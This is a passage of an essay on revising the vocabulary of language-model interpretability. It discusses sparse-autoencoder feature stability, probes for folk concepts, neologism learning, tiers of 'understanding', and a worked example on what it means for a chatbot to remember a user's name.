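This does not contradict the 2024 result, because two models could follow the same procedure with the work divided differently among their heads. Bali and colleagues compared attention weights, not procedures. They also found that the lists of numbers passing from layer to layer were more alike across runs than the heads were. But they compared the lists using a different similarity measure, which ignores rotations, so we can't directly compare the scores for lists and heads.

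In deeper models, training with an optimiser that keeps the weights from growing too large also made the heads noticeably more consistent, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. A training choice that no user would notice can therefore affect whether a finding carries over to the next model. This makes revising a vocabulary for models different in kind from revising one for brains. Nobody can raise people so that their brains are easier to classify, but a developer could choose a training method partly because it produces parts that researchers can recognise from one model to the next.

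It is unclear whether larger models will resemble each other more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions agreed early in training and then diverged. In larger models they slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but in the smaller ones they never did. This suggests that studying small models overstates how much larger models differ across seeds. But Bali and colleagues found that the middle layers differed more in deeper models, and models that make similar predictions may still compute them differently.

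### Where one feature ends and another begins

A pathologist can find the hippocampus without a theory of memory. Other brain boundaries are less obvious, and anatomy doesn't show what a region does, but it limits where researchers can sensibly draw lines. Models also have parts with exact boundaries, such as layers and attention heads. But the features researchers most want to name come from a sparse autoencoder, and the researcher decides how many it can learn.

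Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete, and made up of features that don't break down into simpler ones.

In a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, a small autoencoder had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger one had three features in its place, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Neuroscientists split memory into different kinds because they had evidence of different mechanisms, whereas the extra base64 features appeared when the researchers allowed the autoencoder more features. That doesn't show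 that the model handles base64 by three mechanisms.

A larger autoencoder may learn different features from a smaller one, rather than finer divisions of the same features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with a single feature. Training penalises using many features at once, so it favours the nine combinations, even though the six features are simpler and represent the same information.

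To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to break down the features of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components and five possible features, a language model picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the original features, so these breakdowns are far from complete. It is also hard to see "starts with E" as a more basic part of the idea of Einstein, though it may be basic for a program that has to spell his name.

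Leask and colleagues also showed that small autoencoders miss features that larger ones find. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 657 had no close counterpart in an autoencoder with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder was considerably worse at reconstructing the model's activations where that phrase occurred. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an autoencoder's size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, but their results are enough to show that a longer list of features isn't automatically closer to the model's own divisions.

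Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained each pair of autoencoders on the same language model and varied only the random seed, so any difference came from the method. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. In a smaller model, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other autoencoder responded to short pieces of words. A researcher using the first autoencoder might name that legal feature, but a colleague using the second would not find it.

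The disagreement may be less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing within about 45 degrees of it. This is a close match because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always near a right angle. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

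Removing the features that reappeared damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones. Encouragingly for anyone who wants to name concepts, the stable features more often responded to phrases or wider groups of meanings, while the unstable ones more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace, or region of possible directions, in every autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an artificial example containing 100 known features. Of these, 80 could point anywhere in a 32-dimensional space and 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 nearly every time. A typical feature learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although the planes found in different runs matched better than chance. Any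 two directions in a plane that don't lie along one line are enough to describe every position in it, and different autoencoders seem to learn different directions.

So a group of features may be better to name than a single feature. The atlas NeuroCogMap also found groups that corresponded across three models. But the shared region in GPT-2 covers around 60% of the available dimensions, which is far too much for one name, and nobody has shown that it divides into smaller regions that are just as stable. A possible counterexample comes from a model that predicts protein structure. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the regions for certain protein motifs overlap little across seeds, though it notes that grouping the features differently might change the result.

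Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any features reappeared from one autoencoder to the next, but automatically written descriptions of the features could score well. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is worth naming. Reappearance is a better test, but it is not sufficient, because autoencoders can find the same features and share the same fault. An older type of autoencoder has almost no unstable features, but it reconstructs the model's activations less accurately.

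Model internals lack natural boundaries, which makes a vocabulary for them harder to revise, because two researchers can disagree about a feature without either being wrong. A biologist who doubts a colleague's description of the hippocampus can look at the same structure, but interpretability researchers have to establish that they have identified the same feature before they can argue about what it does.

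### No common ancestor

When neuroscientists applied categories from human research to monkeys, they had some reason to expect the categories to fit, because humans and monkeys share ancestry and have the same structures in the medial temporal lobe. Researchers were still confused about monkeys' memory at first, but because of the shared anatomy they knew where in the brain to look.

Language models share no ancestors with animals. Krickel and Goddu propose that two species share a capacity if the same developmental mechanism produces it in both, so we might ask whether training counts as development. Children and models both learn language from examples, but training adjusts a model's weights to improve its prediction of the next token, and nobody has shown that a child's brain learns that way. A description loose enough to cover both processes, such as "adjusting to examples", would also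 cover almost any other kind of learning.

The same training procedure produces all of a model's abilities, so if that procedure were the developmental mechanism, it would give no reason to separate memory from attention or any other ability. A researcher could try to separate abilities by when their components appear, as Trott's work might allow, but two abilities that appear together may still depend on different components.

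Ancestry is more useful for comparing models with each other. Developers often make a new model by starting from an old one's weights and training it further. A finding about the old model is therefore a reasonable first guess about the new one, though the further training may have changed the relevant part.

A category can apply to two things without common descent, as "eye" does to the visual organs of insects and mammals. A psychological term might apply to models and people in the same way, as Khalidi's view of kinds would allow. But anyone who applies one has to show what models and people have in common in each case, and can't assume that other facts about people also hold for models. This makes borrowed words harder to revise, but it doesn't affect a term like "induction head", which never depended on a comparison with animals.

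### What a probe for "fear" can show

Language models also differ from brains in that they learn from text written by people who already use folk categories such as fear. A model will predict the next word in a ghost story better if its activations carry information about which characters are afraid.

We should therefore expect a probe for fear to succeed even if fear is only a topic the model can write about, like the French Revolution. Fear would be part of the model's organisation only if some state that works like fear influenced how the model handles many different tasks, including tasks whose text has nothing to do with fear.

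A successful probe adds little evidence if it was nearly certain to succeed either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that fear helps to organise a certain model. The probe will succeed with a probability of 0.99 if fear does help to organise the model, and 0.95 if the model has only learned how people write about fear. By Bayes' theorem, success has a Bayes factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises the 10% to just 10.4%. Failure would be more informative, because its Bayes factor is 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2, which would lower the 10% to about 2.2%.

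The same reasoning applies to discarded categories. Physicians once explained temperament by four bodily fluids and attributed melancholy to black bile. Models are trained on many old books, so a probe could probably learn to distinguish melancholic characters from choleric ones. This would not show that the model has a melancholic temperament or that the theory of the four fluids was right.

Brain research has a milder version of this problem, since a classifier trained on people's brain scans may detect the concept of fear rather than fear itself. But neuroscientists can also study rats, which have no language, and test whether some state in the rat functions as fear does. Every language model has learned from language. Developers could try training one on text with all mention of fear removed, to see whether a similar state still forms. They would have to remove descriptions of its signs,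 such as a pounding heart or a dash for the door, as well as the word, and a model trained without so much ordinary human behaviour might be odd in other ways.

Interventions are more informative than probes, but a model that writes more cautious replies when researchers strengthen a "fear" direction may only be imitating a frightened character. To find out, they would need to look at choices the model would make differently if it had a state that works like fear than if it were only imitating one.

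This objection applies less to categories that nobody writes about. Two examples are the direction that tracks whether a statement would be true without its "not" and the Othello network's division of discs into the current player's and the opponent's. Neither is likely to have come from people's descriptions.

Learning from human text therefore makes folk categories easier to find in a model and harder to test. A search for them could confirm all of everyday psychology without telling us how the model works. The results might still be good evidence about the text, such as which situations people tend to describe as frightening. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that what researchers find inside scientific models in general can suggest hypotheses about the world the models learned from, but that confirming those hypotheses requires independent evidence.

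### How long the words might last

Because the human brain has not noticeably changed since Scoville operated on H.M. in 1953, researchers could test a prediction about amnesia on new patients in 2005 and count the result as evidence about the same memory systems. Neuroscientists can also be confident that the hippocampus will remain part of the human brain throughout their careers.

Machine learning researchers can't count on the parts they name carrying over to later models. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, most translation networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward. Someone who had spent the early 2010s naming the parts of those networks would have found few of the same parts in the models that replaced them. The term "induction head" could stop applying in the same way, because it names a type of attention head. A model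 built without attention can't have one, even if it continues repeated sequences just as well.

New models also arrive much faster than new designs. The NeuroCogMap atlas covers Gemma 2 models, which were already about two years old when it appeared. Researchers would have to repeat much of the work to learn which of the atlas's groups exist in a newer model. If a vocabulary for models took 23 years to settle, as the first division of memory did, it might by then describe systems that nobody uses.

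Names for what a model does should last longer than names for its parts and mechanisms, which may become obsolete when the architecture changes. A 2025 study by James Michaelov and colleagues, cited by Bali and colleagues, followed transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, through training. According to its title, the phases of the models' behaviour were consistent across architectures. But folk categories ran into trouble because they were based on behaviour, and two systems can behave alike for different reasons. A vocabulary for models based on behaviour may likewise group different mechanisms under one name.

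Names for procedures might avoid both problems. "Find the repeated name and copy the other one" doesn't mention attention heads, so it could apply to a recurrent network, but it is specific enough that researchers could show a particular network does something else. So far, the evidence that procedures persist comes from one family of transformers, and nobody knows how many would persist in a different design.

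Turnover in model designs does help with revision. Developers keep producing new systems and can store exact copies of old ones, so researchers can test a category on several designs side by side. Neuroscientists who want to know whether a category holds beyond the human brain can compare only the species that evolution has left. If a category supports the same predictions in recurrent networks, transformers and later designs, that is good evidence that it is a kind and not a quirk of one design. A term that fails this test can still be useful for a few years to developers looking for faults in models now in use.

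## How could machine learning revise its vocabulary?

Neuroscientists revised "memory" mostly by adding adjectives to it, and machine learning researchers could do the same with words like "understanding". They could also invent new words, keep a shared registry of what each term means and what evidence supports it, or reserve everyday words for the behaviour of whole systems. These approaches address different problems, so researchers could combine them.

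### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for neologisms. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. In one of their examples, researchers successfully taught four top grandmasters new chess ideas extracted from the program AlphaZero.

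Hewitt and colleagues also think that using a new word helps researchers resist their wish to find something familiar. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked fairly well whether a passage was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that whatever the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

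Their method for teaching a model a word relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model.

1. They add a new token to the vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, which they can copy from an unrelated word.
2. They put the new word into ordinary instructions, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each instruction with one response that has the quality they want and one that lacks it.
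3. They adjust the new embedding in small steps so that the model gives the first response a higher probability relative to the second. They change nothing else, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In one demonstration, Google's Gemma model repeatedly tried to guess a randomly chosen whole number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit the number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). Gemma did far better when given a new word trained to mean "varied".

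Only one of the researchers' three demonstrations tried to capture a category of the model's own. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the best and worst of them. Responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's scoring when the prompt asked for "extremely" this quality and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not", which is a modest difference.

Later the same year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven qualities, including flattery, wrong answers and answers of a single sentence. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

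(score with the new word − usual score) ÷ (score of the training examples − usual score)

The model usually wrote about 43 sentences per answer, while the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, reducing answers to about two sentences. Across the seven words, the average was 92%, but the word for long answers closed only 36% of its gap.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what its new words meant, and tested its replies by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. In an early trial, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms", and they are some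 of the better evidence that models and people use words differently.

The substitution test shows that a description has the right effect, but not that it is accurate. For the wrong-answer word, a second model summarised the first model's explanations into an instruction that included replying with random characters and making spelling mistakes. This instruction closed 127% of the gap, meaning that it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples, but it is not an accurate definition of "wrong". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about both papers, acknowledges that the conditions under which models can describe their new words are still unknown.

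Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words can describe any concept, because long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Without "house", we would have no "houseboat". But Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that plain English worked about as well as a new word for one simple quality and better for another. In the model Mistral 7B, a new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap and an ordinary instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. Using both new words in one prompt worked worse than using either alone, and closed only 23.4% of the gap for the children's answers.

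These tests favour the objection, because English already has words for "short" and "suitable for children". A fairer test would use a quality that people find hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues came closest with a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign higher probability. Using the word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for giving the model five examples. For short answers, though, five examples succeeded 92% of the time and a new word 74%. They also trained the probability word together with words for "short" and "containing numbers", and when they asked for all three qualities at once, the words did better than examples. Park and colleagues trained their two words in separate runs, which may be why those words combined so badly.

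The main drawback of this approach is that the new words are hard to share. An embedding is a list of numbers fitted to one model, so another model can't use it directly, and a person can't learn anything by reading it. Each word also refers to an effect on the output, which several mechanisms might produce. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, have since used the idea to add skills to a model, which doesn't require anyone to understand the new words.

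### Grading "understanding"

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) keep the word "understanding" but divide it into three tiers, which they tie to mechanisms.

| Tier | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites the different ways in which something appears | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures |
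| State of the world | Links between features that record facts, or a record that changes with events | A link from the bridge to San Francisco; the Othello network's record of the board |
| Principled | A circuit that generates many facts from one rule | A small network's procedure for modular addition |

Their best example is the addition network, which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on sums that wrap round to zero at 113. It soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on others, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. To track memorisation and the general procedure for adding separately during training, the researchers disabled the components that carried out the general procedure in one test and everything else in another. The general procedure had formed before accuracy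 on new sums jumped, and the jump came as the network discarded its memorised answers.

If we know only that the network "understands" modular addition, we can't predict whether it will solve a sum it hasn't seen. We can if we grade that understanding, because memorised facts cover only the training sums and the general procedure covers the rest. Splitting a term should support predictions of this kind.

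Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise the main difficulty, which is that large models tend to use many mechanisms at once on a problem. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is around 92, while others work out that it ends in 95 or in 5. Together they give the right answer, but none of them is the rule for addition. In tests of logic, researchers found a circuit that correctly followed the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the content could override it. The circuits of such a model would show principled understanding even though its answers might not. The tiers therefore describe a particular mechanism on a particular task better than they describe a whole model.

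Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude from this that models lack understanding. People look for a few simple principles partly because they can't hold a thousand rules of thumb in mind, and a model doesn't have that limit.

Beckmann and Queloz took the tiers from philosophical accounts of understanding and then found mechanisms to match, whereas the kinds of memory came from dissociations. The tests on the addition network come close to showing that memorised facts and a general rule can operate separately, but researchers would have to repeat them in a large model doing ordinary tasks.

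Keeping a familiar word also means keeping its associations. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, use the term "glosslighting" for giving an everyday word a narrow technical meaning, benefiting from the everyday meaning, and retreating to the narrow one when challenged. One of their examples is the 2022 paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, but its title says that the prompts elicit reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues don't accuse every such writer of intending to mislead, since the effect is foreseeable either way. "Principled understanding" could cause the same problem, because headline writers will probably drop "principled".

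### A registry that researchers would use

Researchers could also keep their current terms and record in one place what each term means, which tasks measure it and what evidence for it they have found inside models. The Cognitive Atlas is a similar record for psychology, but it did not lead laboratories to change their terms. The Gene Ontology has been far more successful, with over 45,000 terms and 134,000 relations after two decades, according to Dubova and Goldstone. Biologists consult it for facts they don't yet know about their genes, whereas the Atlas is mostly a record of psychologists' views.

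A registry for machine learning could offer more than either, because it could run its own tests. The entry for "induction head" would include code for the repeated-string test, and the registry would run it on each new open model and publish the results. "Hallucination" would need at least two entries, one for departures from a source text and one for false statements. A developer could submit a model and find out which entries apply to it, even if researchers still disagreed about the nature of the mind.

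Automatic testing would also help with models going out of date, since entries that only described old results would soon lose their value. But a few other things would be needed before people used it:

- Each entry needs a permanent label that authors can cite beside the familiar word, so that their papers remain easy to find.
- The registry has to separate evidence that information is present from evidence that the model uses it, or every successful probe would count as a discovery.
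- It has to include failures, such as a feature that disappeared when someone retrained the sparse autoencoder.
- Somebody has to pay curators to remove duplicates, or digit span will end up in the list four times again.

Even then, researchers might not bother unless conferences or funders asked for it, and running interventions on every new model would be expensive.

The more serious objection is that a successful registry could make bad categories permanent. Dubova and Goldstone give the periodic table as an example. Chemists have proposed hundreds of other arrangements of the elements, but since accepting Mendeleev's they have put great effort into fitting everything into it, and an international task group has had to consider where some of the rare earths belong. Earth scientists have a separate table that groups elements by how they behave geologically. A registry could allow for this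 by filing results under the test that produced them and treating words like "memory" as labels that anyone can attach or dispute. If a category later turned out to be wrong, researchers could regroup the results without collecting them again, though they would still lack results from any test that nobody had thought to add.

### Different words for wholes and parts

Dewhurst argues that everyday mental words describe whole people, so discoveries about the brain's parts can't refute them. Machine learning researchers could similarly use words like "remembers" only for what a complete system does, and use terms that describe how its parts work, such as "induction head", for the parts themselves.

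Linguistics shows how terms for behavior can be useful even when the mechanisms behind it are unknown. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends linguistic theory as a valid account of observable language, even where its relation to underlying mechanisms is unclear. Similarly, a researcher can establish that a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects, and predict that it will write "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "is", without knowing which attention heads are responsible.

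The rule would exclude some names already in use. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in two Pythia models and in OLMo, a different model family. Its tests prompt a model for a fact before and after the text gives someone a conflicting belief, and also check whether the model can report that belief. The heads therefore have to do with keeping facts apart from other people's beliefs, but someone who saw only the name could easily suppose that they contain the model's own beliefs.

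This is probably the easiest of the four approaches, since it requires no new words and no committee. But many of the questions people care about concern how the parts relate to the whole. A developer building a deception detector wants to know which internal activity leads to deceptive behaviour. If she can't call it a "deception feature", she will have to write "the feature that makes deceptive answers more likely", which is clumsier but makes clear what she should have tested. The rule also doesn't help us decide when to split a word for behaviour. "Hallucination" describes what a whole system does, but it may cover several kinds of error that need different treatments.

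### Revising "the model remembers the user's name"

Suppose a chatbot greets a user, Ines, by name, and someone explains this by saying that the model remembers her name. The name could have come from any of the places where the model or its software stores information, or from none of them.

- Ines gave her name earlier in the conversation, and attention heads copied it from there.
- The software saved her name in a note and added the note to the text the model receives.
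- The developer trained the model on her past conversations, and its weights now link her name to some cue, such as her account number. There has to be a cue, because the same weights serve every user. Beckmann and Queloz report that the model would retrieve such a link mainly through its multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.
- Her email address was in the text, and the model worked out her name from it.

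The developer can tell these sources apart by putting a different name in each. Suppose Ines's name was in the training data. The developer edits the conversation so that the user calls herself Marta, changes the name in the saved note to Clara, and changes the email address to one that suggests Ruth. The developer then asks the model for the user's name. If it answers "Clara", the name came from the note. *Mechanist* relies on a similar conflict between what a model learned in training and what its input contains.

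This shows which source determines the answer when the sources give different names, but several may contribute when they give the same one. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway makes sports in general more likely while another makes basketball more likely. The developer should therefore restore the original name everywhere and remove the sources one at a time, then in combination, to see when the model stops producing it. If the model still produces "Ines" when given only the account number, she can ask the same question of a copy saved before the training on Ines's conversations. If that copy also produces "Ines", it must have guessed the name or learned it elsewhere.

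She doesn't need to disable any attention heads to do this. Disabling heads would help her find out how the model copies a name from the text, but it is a worse way to find out where the name came from, because other heads may make up for a missing one.

Depending on the results, one of these sentences would replace the original.

| Replacement | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| "The model copies the user's name from earlier in the conversation." | It will not know the name in a new conversation |
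| "The software saved the user's name and shows it to the model each time." | It will know the name in a new conversation until someone deletes the note |
| "The model learned in training to connect the user's name with her account number." | Deleting the note and the conversation will not remove the name, and a stranger who types the number may be told it |
| "The model infers the user's name from her email address." | It will get the name wrong for someone who uses her husband's address |

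Suppose the test points to the saved note, and the developer replaces the model overnight with a newer one. If the old model itself remembered Ines, we would expect the new one not to know her, because they have never talked. The replacement sentence implies that the new model will greet her by name the next morning.

"The chatbot remembers Ines's name" can stay if "the chatbot" means the whole product, including its software and notes. The original sentence wrongly credited the model with something the rest of the system did.

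### What revision costs

Ines wants to know whether the company has kept her name and how to get rid of it, rather than hear about context and weights. "This app has saved your name, and you can delete it in settings" answers both questions and is more accurate than "the model remembers you". Other words are harder to replace for the public. LaCroix and colleagues mention a recommendation by Luccioni and Anna Rogers that scientific papers avoid even the term "language model" in favour of terms for the underlying architecture. An engineer could use "decoder-only transformer", but most newspaper readers would learn nothing from it.

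Dropping a psychological word can also make useful research harder to find. Psychologists have long studied how people remember a fact but forget or mistake where they learned it, which is close to what the test with four names examines. Someone who writes only about "context retrieval" is unlikely to come across those experiments. Mentioning "memory" once, with a note on which kind of storage is meant, would be enough to keep the connection to that research.

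New terms can also carry over the assumptions of the words they replace. Hewitt and colleagues initialized the embedding of their word for wrong answers with that of "single", which they chose because it was neutral. When asked for synonyms of the new word, the model produced "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini", which are closer to "single" than to "wrong". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The new words apparently kept some of the meaning of the words they started from.

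People also influenced these words in a less visible way. The training examples for flattery came from a language model that the researchers had told to flatter the user, so an ordinary idea of flattery determined what the new word could mean. "Copies" and "saved" in the replacement sentences are also borrowed, from office work. They are less likely to mislead than "remembers" because a developer can check whether the name changes when she edits the text and disappears when she deletes the note.
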